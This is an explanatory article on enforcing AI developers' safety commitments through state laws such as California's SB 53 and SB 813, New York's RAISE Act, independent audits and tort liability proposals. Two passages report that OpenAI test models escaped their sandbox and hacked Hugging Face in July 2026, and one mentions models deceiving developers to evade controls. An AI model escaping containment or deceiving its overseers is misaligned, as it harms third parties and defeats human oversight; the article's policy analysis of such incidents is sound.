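# Enforcing AI developers' safety commitments through liability rules and independent audits

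## How promises, outside checks and legal consequences fit together

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer about how it will test, secure, release or report on its models. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made many such promises since 2023, some in joint statements with governments and some in their own documents. Most carry no penalty if broken. A developer that skips a promised test saves time and money, and usually nobody outside the company is responsible for checking whether the test was done.

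Several proposals would combine independent audits with liability rules. Auditors would check whether developers did what they promised, and liability rules would determine who is legally responsible for the harm when they did not. Each tool is weak alone, because a developer can ignore an audit that has no consequences, and a court has little evidence if there is no record of what happened inside the company.

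### What an enforceable commitment needs

A developer might promise to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. For that promise to bind, its wording must be specific enough to verify, someone other than the developer must check whether it was kept, other people must be able to see the finding, a breach must have a legal consequence, and whoever is liable must be able to pay.

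If the developer had promised only to "take biological risks seriously," an auditor could spend a month on site and still have nothing to report, because almost any conduct would fit that promise. The specific promise lets the auditor compare the release date with the test log.

If nobody checks, the developer is the only witness. A careful company that ran the tests and a careless one that did not can publish the same sentence, and customers have no way to reward the careful one. Much the same happens when an auditor does check but the report goes to the company's board and stops there. Prosecutors, insurers and injured people cannot act on a finding they never see. (They may not need all of it. Detailed results of a weapons test could help a weapon-builder, so a regulator might read the whole report while the public reads the verdict.)

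A visible breach with no legal consequence leaves only embarrassment. That may be enough for some companies some of the time.

People often overlook whether a developer could pay the damages it owes. If a court awards $10 billion against a developer worth $1 billion, the victims collect only a tenth of the award. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay the full damages judgment-proof. The shortfall also weakens the incentive to prevent harm, since a company that can lose at most $1 billion has no financial reason to spend more on preventing a $10 billion disaster than on preventing a $1 billion one.

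### The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, lists the announcement as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Nine more companies signed later, bringing the total to sixteen.

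The full text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains eight promises. The companies agreed to red-team their models (attack them on purpose to find dangerous behavior) and to work toward sharing information about risks. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They would develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and video, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, prioritize research on societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. Promises that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than the company's own best existing model. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

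Some of these promises are much easier to test than others. Readers can check whether a company has published the report it promised for each significant new release. The companies also "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams," a promise so vague that no evidence could show they had broken it. The promise about model weights is fairly precise, since it limits access to staff whose jobs require it, but outsiders cannot see who has access. The text does not appoint anyone to check compliance or set any penalty, so researchers who later scored the companies had to rely on what the companies chose to make public.

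Appointing a checker does not ensure that the checks happen either. At the UK's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. This is a single press report, and access may have come later. Still, the institute had a reasonably clear promise but no legal right to enforce it.

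The next round of commitments was more demanding on paper. On May 21, 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The first sixteen signatories included American companies as well as Mistral AI in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai in China. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France, stating which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and what it then does. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

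That last promise is about as strong as a voluntary commitment gets. But each company sets its own thresholds and may revise its approach if it explains the change publicly. The text is even weaker on outside checks, because companies need only explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part, and a company could comply by saying that none do.

The same paragraph of the Seoul text separates two questions an outsider might ask, and almost every later dispute about auditing depends on the difference. A compliance audit is an outside check of whether a developer followed its own safety framework. If the framework requires a biological-weapons test before release, and the logs show that staff finished the test two days after release, the developer fails. An adequacy assessment is an outside judgment of whether the framework and its safeguards are good enough. A developer that runs its test on time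 for every model passes the compliance audit, but it should fail the adequacy assessment if the test consists of twenty textbook questions that reveal little about real danger.

### The step to quasi-binding promises

California took the first legal step in the United States toward enforcing AI developers' safety commitments with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. Because the act requires compliance, a large developer that ignores its own framework now breaks state law as well as its word. These commitments are better described as "quasi-binding" than "binding" because the developer, rather than the state,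 writes them.

Singer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out the act, that companies design the safeguards because they know the most about the technology, and government bodies get the power to verify what companies claim. John Bailey defends this approach in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

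New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up nearly the same as California's law, but took longer to finalize. Legislators passed a first version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final one on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The details below come from AGORA's copy of the California act and the New York State Senate's amending bill.

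| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations | Same |
| "Large" developer | Over $500 million in revenue the year before, with affiliates | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Maximum penalty for breaking one's own framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
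| Who can sue for it | State attorney general only | State attorney general; the act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The two acts supply some of the five links but leave others weak. Both require the framework to cover ten topics, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its own models, but neither sets the level of risk that counts as too high. A developer that writes precise thresholds therefore gives the attorney general more to enforce than one that writes vague thresholds, so developers have a reason to be vague. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

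Neither act requires an outside audit. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risk, and reports on new models must state to what extent outside evaluators took part. Beyond that, the states depend on what companies file and what insiders tell them. SB 53 forbids retaliation against safety staff who report violations or serious dangers. The public can see the frameworks, with redactions for trade secrets and security, but not the incident reports, which both states exempt from their public-records laws.

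The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer at the $500 million revenue floor, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and the leading developers earn far more than that. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists an amendment that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Frontier developers below the revenue floor must also report incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so.

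Neither act requires developers to carry insurance or set money aside to pay victims. Under both, catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A company can count as "large" while earning only $500 million a year, half that property damage threshold.

An early test of SB 53 went badly. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the incident fell outside the act's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that the public learned of it because OpenAI came forward. California officials believed it did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's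 first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is unsurprising, because most categories in the act's definition of a critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. The exception covers models that deceive their own developer to get around its controls, but only where the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The legislative analysis that lists the cut in the fine also lists an amendment narrowing certain categories to incidents that result in harm. OpenAI, which had opposed the act, has since asked the state to extend it to models still in training or evaluation.

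New York is still hiring for its AI oversight office, which is part of the Department of Financial Services. The office got its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). It opened registration for large developers on November 10, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office can make its own rules, including new reporting requirements, so New York's version of the law may become stricter without another vote.

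Congress may also override both acts. An executive order of December 11, 2025, told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A bipartisan House draft would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override them, but it would impose a federal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, September 2026).

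### What ordinary liability law adds

Both state acts leave existing legal rights and remedies intact. Their fines go to the state, so someone harmed by an AI system must sue for compensation under tort law.

Most such suits rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is negligent. A court judges what is reasonable by a standard of care, the level of precaution it expects from someone in the defendant's position. It compares a surgeon with other competent surgeons, for example. Frontier AI has no settled profession to use for comparison, so a court might look to published safety frameworks, among other sources.

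The injured person must also prove causation, meaning that the defendant's failure led to the harm. A pharmacist who mislabels a bottle is not liable for the death of a patient who never opened it. Causation will often be the hard part to prove in AI cases. If a developer skips a biological-weapons test it promised to run, and an attacker then works entirely from library books, the broken promise did not cause the attack. The RAISE Act expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that some other person or factor was responsible.

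Under strict liability, a defendant is responsible for the harm it causes, however careful it was. If a demolition firm's explosives crack a neighbor's wall, for example, the firm generally has to pay as long as the neighbor can show that the blast caused the crack. In a negligence case, a clean audit is evidence that the developer was careful, but it doesn't affect whether the developer has to pay under strict liability. The work of passing the audit may still have made the harm less likely.

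A safe harbor protects a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. Under a well-known safe harbor in US copyright law, a website that hosts its users' uploads can avoid damages for their infringements if, among other things, it promptly removes the material after a complaint. An AI safe harbor could make passing an audit the condition, and its effect would then depend heavily on whether the auditor checked compliance or adequacy.

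Proposals for strengthening commitments combine these pieces in different ways. Some would give a company partial protection from lawsuits if it passes an audit by a government-approved private body, called an independent verification organization, as California's SB 813 proposed. Others would keep developers fully exposed to lawsuits, because they think the prospect of paying for harm makes companies careful. Another group wants the law to require audits and back them with fines, as Illinois has done. Skeptics of legal enforcement would leave commitments voluntary, because they worry that binding rules will lock in immature tests or teach companies to promise less. And some would assign the checking to a government body with its own experts and the legal power to demand access.

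## The case for exchanging certified audits for protection from lawsuits

Government-licensed private auditors are central to regulatory markets, an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). They argue that legislatures and agencies know too little about AI to turn what the public wants into workable rules. They also don't trust the industry to regulate itself, because it doesn't answer to voters. Under their proposal, the government would decide what outcome it wants and license private regulators, who would compete to find the best way of reaching it. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which.

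For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum number of deaths per billion miles. One private regulator might inspect the software, and another might monitor cars on the road. Carmakers would tend to pick whichever was cheapest and least intrusive, and that would be fine as long as the government watched the death rate and revoked the license of any regulator whose clients exceeded the maximum.

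Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, made the scheme voluntary and added the legal reward. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers that opt in and earn a certificate get protection from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models. If a criminal used a certified model to write software that shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. Ball would withhold the protection from developers that were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could also withdraw it from a developer that broke the rules, and the government could revoke the body's license if it ignored violations.

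The nonprofit Fathom proposed a similar model to state legislatures. It sponsored California's SB 813, which came closest to putting the whole exchange into law.

### Why a developer would volunteer

A careful developer can't know in advance what a jury will call reasonable care. Supporters of the exchange think that a certificate could settle much of that question before anyone gets hurt, and that developers would accept close inspection to get one. Pillsbury, a law firm that advises AI companies, called the first version of SB 813 a "certification shield" and suggested that companies include certification in their legal defense and insurance planning.

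Some made-up numbers show why the size of the reward matters. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of losing a $2 billion lawsuit, for an expected cost of $20 million a year. If a certificate blocks all such lawsuits, the developer comes out ahead by paying anything up to $20 million a year for audits and the safety work needed to pass them. If the certificate only cuts the chance of losing by a tenth, it is worth $2 million a year, and a $5 million audit no longer pays for itself on legal grounds. (A judgment-proof developer would value the shield less, because it could never pay the full $2 billion anyway.)

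Fathom also claims advantages that don't depend on protection from lawsuits. In a letter quoted in the Assembly's bill analysis, it argues that private verifiers can update their tests as fast as the technology changes, put technical experts in charge of standards, and work across state lines. It expects a "race to the top," with certified companies winning customers from uncertified ones. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, also liked the voluntary approach, but in *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* it warned lawmakers against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify companies.

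Fathom's precedents include LEED, a rating system for green buildings, and the board that writes American accounting standards, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). These show that private bodies can write standards that whole industries use. They are weaker support for giving protection from lawsuits in return, since a LEED rating doesn't protect a builder from being sued if a roof collapses.

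### How the exchange would work

The spring 2025 versions of SB 813 describe the mechanism in most detail. They called the private certifiers "multistakeholder regulatory organizations," and later versions renamed them independent verification organizations (IVOs). The bodies are much the same, though their powers changed.

A nonprofit that wanted to certify medical chatbots would first apply to California's attorney general for a three-year license, called a designation. Its application would have to include a plan covering its staff, testing methods and independence from the AI industry. The attorney general could accept or reject the plan but not change it.

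The plan would also contain the safety standard. The attorney general would have to decide whether the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk," but the bill didn't say how much risk was acceptable. A later version, from January 2026, explicitly had each applicant propose its own definition, along with measurements and targets. This departs from Hadfield and Clark, who leave the choice of outcome to the government.

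The nonprofit would audit whether the developer had taken "heightened care" and followed best practices before and after release. The developer would have to disclose the risks it found and any incidents. This is mostly an adequacy assessment, because the nonprofit would apply its own standard as well as checking whether the developer had kept its promises.

A chatbot that passed would get a certificate. The nonprofit had to specify in its plan how long certificates would last and how large an update to the chatbot would require a new one. The legal protection applied only if the certificate was in force when the injury happened.

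The nonprofit had to decertify a chatbot that stopped meeting its requirements. The attorney general could revoke the nonprofit's own designation if its plan was misleading, if it systematically ignored the plan, if it lost its independence, if it used obsolete methods, or if a certified product caused significant harm.

### How California's legal reward shrank

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records. In March 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney replaced that text with the certification scheme, which he rewrote repeatedly over the next 17 months. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), part of the news outlet's database of California legislation, contains the successive versions.

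| Version | Who approves the private certifiers | What a certificate or audit does in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Defeats the claim, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Creates a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Nothing stated |
| July 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency, with criteria from a commission | "Relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |
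| Law signed September 9, 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Same as July 2026 |

The first version of SB 813 made certification an affirmative defense, which is a fact that defeats a claim if the defendant proves it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, called this "near total immunity." In its example, a company buys a certified AI application for its self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and puts the vehicles on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian.

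Under ordinary law, the pedestrian's family could sue both the fleet company and the developer, and would have to prove carelessness and causation. Under the March 2025 version, either defendant could win by producing the certificate, unless the family proved intentional misconduct. Proving even gross carelessness would not be enough. The family would then receive no compensation, though the certifier might lose its designation.

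The committee's staff thought this would make the public less safe. Once certified, a developer would have little financial reason to do more than the certificate required. A fleet company might even avoid looking for problems, so that nobody could later show it had caused harm intentionally. The staff also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards.

Trial lawyers and consumer groups pressed the same point. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that a company could already cite its compliance with good standards as evidence of care, so honest certification didn't need a special defense. If the standards were poor, the group saw no reason for injured people to lose their rights. Another coalition, which included the Children's Advocacy Institute, pointed out that a developer would keep its protection even while the attorney general was revoking the certifier's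 designation. Trial lawyers have a financial interest in preserving lawsuits, but the committee's staff reached much the same conclusion.

McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption, and the committee approved the bill 10-0. The change helped the pedestrian's family because the presumption covered only developers, so the fleet company lost its protection. The family could also now overcome the developer's protection. The court would start by assuming the developer had taken reasonable care, but the family could rebut that with evidence, such as a test log showing that engineers knew about the fault.

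The presumption may have been weaker than it sounds. In a negligence case the family already has to prove that the developer was careless, and under the May 2025 text, any admissible evidence that the court found contrary could overcome the presumption. The presumption also concerned only reasonable care, so it would not obviously have helped a developer facing a strict liability claim. Its main effect might have come before trial, because lawyers who are paid only if their client recovers money might turn down a case against a certified developer or settle it for less.

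By January 2026, McNerney had removed the presumption too. The floor analysis from that month gives no reason for the change, and its cost estimate still describes the presumption as part of the bill. The Consumer Attorneys and the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, now complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives." The Senate passed the bill 31-7.

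In June, McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced they would amend SB 813 and her AB 1405 to work together, as MLex reported. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. SB 813 provides for the more expert IVOs, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) calls "effectively super-auditors."

That July 2026 analysis also contains the amendment making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. It lists the amendment among several changes McNerney accepted in response to stakeholders, but does not identify who requested it.

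In August the planned standards commission was dropped from the bill as well. The Assembly Appropriations Committee had estimated that it would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, and the state's Department of Technology worried that it would duplicate work under SB 53. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could know enough to set standards for every industry that uses AI. The Government Operations Agency took over choosing IVOs, and the Assembly passed the bill 67-6. CIO Dive reported that Governor Newsom signed it together with AB 1405.

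Under the law as signed, the pedestrian's family can sue much as they could have without SB 813. The developer can show the court a good audit, and the family can argue that the auditors missed the fault. If the auditors warned of a problem that the developer then ignored, the family might use the audit as evidence. Audits are voluntary, and failing to meet a standard under SB 813 doesn't by itself make a company liable.

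Even the provision on audits as evidence will take time to have an effect. It applies to audits that follow a standard identified under the law, and the agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs. The Business Software Alliance, the only group listed as opposing the final bill, said that the law doesn't define these "identified standards." It also worried that courts would come to expect audits that are supposed to be voluntary. That could happen, because a developer that skipped an audit its competitors had passed might struggle to explain why to a jury.

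Anthropic supported the final bill even though it no longer included the liability protection. It wrote that ordinary AI audits check a company's internal controls, while IVOs can assess the models themselves and "check the homework" of developers. OpenAI called the two laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement, according to CIO Dive.

### Other versions of the bargain

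Other bills offer developers legal protection in return for less than SB 813 originally required. The federal Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, doesn't require certification. A developer would have to publish and update a model card (a summary of how it built and tested a model, and where the model fails) and the instructions that govern the model's behavior. In return, it would be immune from civil suits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used the model and a client suffered harm, unless the developer acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct. The bill has not become law.

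Under the RISE Act, an injured patient could at least sue the doctor, who would still be responsible for using the AI tool properly. Doctors usually carry malpractice insurance. But if the doctor used the tool sensibly and the fault lay in the model, the patient might recover nothing.

Illinois SB 3444 covers much larger harms. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would shield a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the term covers events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, property damage of at least $1 billion, and the use of AI to develop weapons such as biological weapons. A developer could also qualify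 by agreeing to follow European Union safety rules or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

OpenAI backed the bill, according to a Wired report cited by Tolomia (2026) in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. The bill would appeal to developers because it would protect them from the biggest lawsuits in return for documents much like the safety frameworks and new-model reports that California already requires large frontier developers to publish. Someone injured in a chemical attack would have to prove that the developer was reckless, which is harder than proving it was careless, and no outsider would have checked whether the published protocol was any good.

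Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill set a very low bar and was unlikely to pass. In Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI Project said its poll found that 90 percent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. That figure deserves some caution, because a question about exempting companies from liability is likely to get a hostile answer, and Wisor's summary doesn't mention what the companies would do in return. On May 22, 2026, the Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go next. Illinois has since enacted a different law that requires audits.

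Several other states have looked at IVOs. TechNet's letter to the California Assembly committee mentions Ohio's HB 628, which proposes IVOs, and Connecticut's SB 5, which includes a pilot program. Minnesota has a related bill, SF 4636, and Virginia has a study of IVOs due in November 2026. A bipartisan discussion draft in the US House would have a federal center license IVOs, but it would require large frontier developers to hire one, as Hadfield and Clark originally proposed.

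### Giving up the remedy first

The main objection to the exchange is its timing. Under the first version of SB 813, injured people would have lost most of their right to sue as soon as the first certificates came out, but it might have taken years to learn whether the certificates were reliable.

There was little reason to trust the auditors in advance. In a letter about AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent," with no settled procedures or rules for auditors' conduct. Fathom told the Senate Judiciary Committee that probably only a handful of organizations were qualified to certify AI systems, and it named itself as one of them. That doesn't make Fathom's argument wrong, but it does mean that the bill's sponsor hoped to become one of the few sellers of a certificate that blocked lawsuits.

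Regulatory markets also work best when the government can see the results. With self-driving cars, it can count deaths and drop a certifier whose clients do badly. With AI-assisted biological attacks, there may be no deaths to count until a disaster happens. A strict certifier and a lax one could have identical records for ten years, and developers would have a strong incentive to hire the lax one. Legislators could require certifiers to report near misses and test results, but the government would need expertise to judge them. Private certifiers were brought in because the government lacked that expertise.

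Supporters can reply that the right to sue protects people less than it seems to. Lawsuits come after the harm, and a victim may be unable to prove what caused it or to collect from a developer that has run out of money. An audit might prevent the harm. Supporters can also point out that the protection is conditional. Ball's version excludes gross negligence, and the May 2025 version of SB 813 let injured people overcome the presumption with evidence. Finally, they can argue that nobody can show audits work if no one buys them, so developers need some reward at the start.

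This reply works much better for the rebuttable presumption than for the affirmative defense. A presumption gives a certified developer some advantage, but the court can still decide that the certificate was worthless. The affirmative defense would have made a careless certifier's mistake binding on people who had no part in choosing the certifier. Supporters of a strong shield would also have to show that legal protection doesn't make developers less careful, since otherwise the audits might only replace precautions developers would have taken anyway.

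It is also unclear how much legal reward developers need before they will agree to audits. Anthropic's support for the final version of SB 813 suggests that at least one frontier developer sees value in outside assessment without such a reward, though supporting a law that creates auditors is a much smaller commitment than opening one's models to them. California will now find out how many developers volunteer. If IVOs build a good record, the legislature could add a presumption later, when courts would have some evidence of how much weight a certificate deserves.

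## The case for keeping developers fully exposed to lawsuits

By the time Governor Newsom signed SB 813, the bill no longer took away anyone's right to sue. Some legal scholars and legislators want to strengthen that right further. They think the prospect of paying for harm should be the main way to enforce safety commitments, with audits serving only as evidence. A developer that tested badly or promised too little would eventually pay for the damage, regardless of its paperwork.

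### Who knows which safeguard works

A developer that has to pay for the damage when its AI breaks into other companies' computers has a reason to use whatever prevents break-ins, including methods nobody outside the company has heard of. Suppose there are five ways to make an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) less likely to break in, and only one works well. A legislature that wanted to require that method would have to identify it before anything went wrong. The developer's engineers are more likely to know which one works, because they have seen the test results, and they can switch methods without waiting for a vote.

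A court needs much less foresight than a legislature. In a negligence case, it looks back at one accident and decides whether the developer took reasonable care. Under strict liability, it doesn't have to judge the developer's safeguards.

Liability also covers cases where a developer only technically keeps a promise, such as by running the test of twenty textbook questions described earlier. If an attacker then uses the model to make a pathogen, the victims are harmed just as much as if the developer had broken the promise.

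Audits would still be useful in court. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a report by a US Commerce Department agency, notes that people harmed by AI often struggle to prove, or even recognize, that an AI system caused the harm. Audits and disclosures could give them evidence. The same report quotes a warning from the nonprofit The Future Society about "liability-washing," in which companies commission audits to escape liability. A court can disregard a bad audit if audits count only as evidence.

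### Weil's proposals

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has developed this position in the most detail. Weil (2024) wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* in response to three scholars who saw lawsuits mainly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrived. He thinks liability should be the main tool because it makes developers bear risks they now impose on other people.

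In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposals, Weil argues that current law does this poorly. Victims have to prove negligence, and courts can seldom award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

Weil's remedy for the first problem is strict liability, which the law already applies to "abnormally dangerous" activities. *Your AI Breaks It?* describes these as uncommon activities that can create large risks for others even when people are careful. Blasting with dynamite is the usual example. Weil would add training and deploying frontier models, so a developer would have to pay if its agent shut down a hospital's network, even if the developer had tested the agent thoroughly.

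Treating the training of frontier models as abnormally dangerous would significantly extend existing law, which doesn't treat writing software that way. The activity is certainly uncommon, since few companies train these models. It is harder to determine whether a large risk remains after a developer has taken every reasonable precaution. Someone who thinks good testing makes the models safe has little reason to put them in the same legal category as dynamite.

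Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the Berkman Klein Center's summary of a talk at Harvard. The insurance would provide some money for victims if the developer couldn't pay.

### Charging for a disaster no court could compensate

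A large enough disaster would exhaust insurance too. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that can reach court, to "pull forward" the liability for those catastrophes.

To illustrate the gap he wants to close with invented numbers, suppose a developer releases an agent with a flaw that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, for an expected loss of $100 million. The flaw also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident with $50 million in damage, for an expected loss of $500,000.

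If the developer is worth $100 billion, it can't lose more than that in the catastrophe, so that risk costs it only $1 million on average. Under ordinary damages, it would therefore expect to pay about $1.5 million for a flaw with an expected cost of $100.5 million.

Under Weil's approach, a court hearing the smaller case would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that could have happened. The smaller accident has only a 1 in 100 chance of happening, so the award has to be 100 times the expected catastrophic loss of $100 million, or $10 billion. The developer then pays an average of $100 million for the catastrophic risk, which equals the expected loss to everyone else.

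Weil discusses the formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. In its basic form, the calculation is:

punitive damages = plaintiff's compensatory damages × (N ÷ CT)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, and CT is the total compensation the developer should expect to owe. In the example, the formula gives $50 million × ($100 million ÷ $500,000), which again comes to $10 billion. If ten companies had each lost $5 million in the accident, each would receive $1 billion.

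The formula also affects which safeguards are worth buying:

| What the developer does | Chance of smaller accident | Chance of catastrophe | Punitive damages if the smaller accident happens | Average punitive cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Halves the risk of the smaller accident | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 | $20 billion | $100 million |
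| Halves the risk of the catastrophe | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200,000 | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Eliminates the smaller accident only | None | 1 in 100,000 | No case to bring | $0 |

A safeguard that halves the risk of catastrophe and does nothing else would save the developer $50 million under punitive damages, but only $500,000 under ordinary damages.

But a developer could escape the whole charge by preventing the smaller accident while leaving the catastrophe just as likely. Weil concedes this danger in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes giving heavy weight to how closely the two risks are correlated. An agent that escapes its test environment and hacks another company, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, has a flaw that might also lead to something much worse. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice probably has no such flaw, so a lawsuit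 over the advice shouldn't carry the same charge.

The award also depends on a probability that nobody knows. If an expert persuades the jury that the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10 million, the $10 billion award falls to $100 million. If the jury believes it was 1 in 1,000, the award rises to $1 trillion. A commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, acknowledges that people may reasonably question how practical the calculation is. Weil's supporters can answer that ordinary damages also rest on an estimate, since they treat most of the catastrophic risk as zero. But a developer's own tests would often be the best evidence of the risk, which could tempt it not to run them. Outside audits would help because they would produce results even if the developer didn't want them.

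Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them even against a careful developer. The LawAI commentary argues that state courts have the power to make this change, and that requiring malice or recklessness fits badly with the goal of deterring harm. The Constitution may be a bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages far above nine times the compensation would rarely be acceptable, and the award in the example is 200 times the compensation. Weil's proposal would depend on courts accepting that a charge for risk differs from an ordinary punishment, which they might not do.

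### The bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) is the most detailed bill on this side of the debate. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on September 29, 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. They could win by showing that the developer designed the system carelessly, gave inadequate warnings, or made a promise about the system that turned out to be false. They could also win by showing that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had "exercised all possible care."

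The rule on false promises could make some safety commitments directly enforceable in court. Suppose a developer announces that its model will refuse to help anyone make nerve gas, and the model helps an attacker who kills someone. The victim's family would have to prove that the model failed to do what the developer promised and that this failure led to the death, but not that the developer was careless. A promise about the company's own conduct, such as having a safety committee meet every month, would be harder to use, because the bill's test is whether the product matched the promise.

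The bill also takes nearly the opposite approach to certificates from the first version of SB 813. A court would have to treat a system as defective if it violated an applicable product safety law, but could still find a defect if the system complied, though it could count compliance in the developer's favor. A system's design includes its testing, its auditing, and any unexpected skills that appear in it, so a developer couldn't defend itself by saying it never meant to build a model that could hack.

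The AI LEAD Act is milder than Weil's plan in some ways. Its strict liability requires proof of a defect, and it doesn't require insurance or provide for special punitive damages. But it covers nearly all AI systems that use machine learning, while Weil focuses mainly on the most advanced ones, and it lets people sue over financial and reputational injury. Bexis (2025), on a blog about drug and medical device lawsuits, objected that the bill's findings seem to draw on chatbot cases in which no court had yet decided who was liable.

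The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and it has not become law. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

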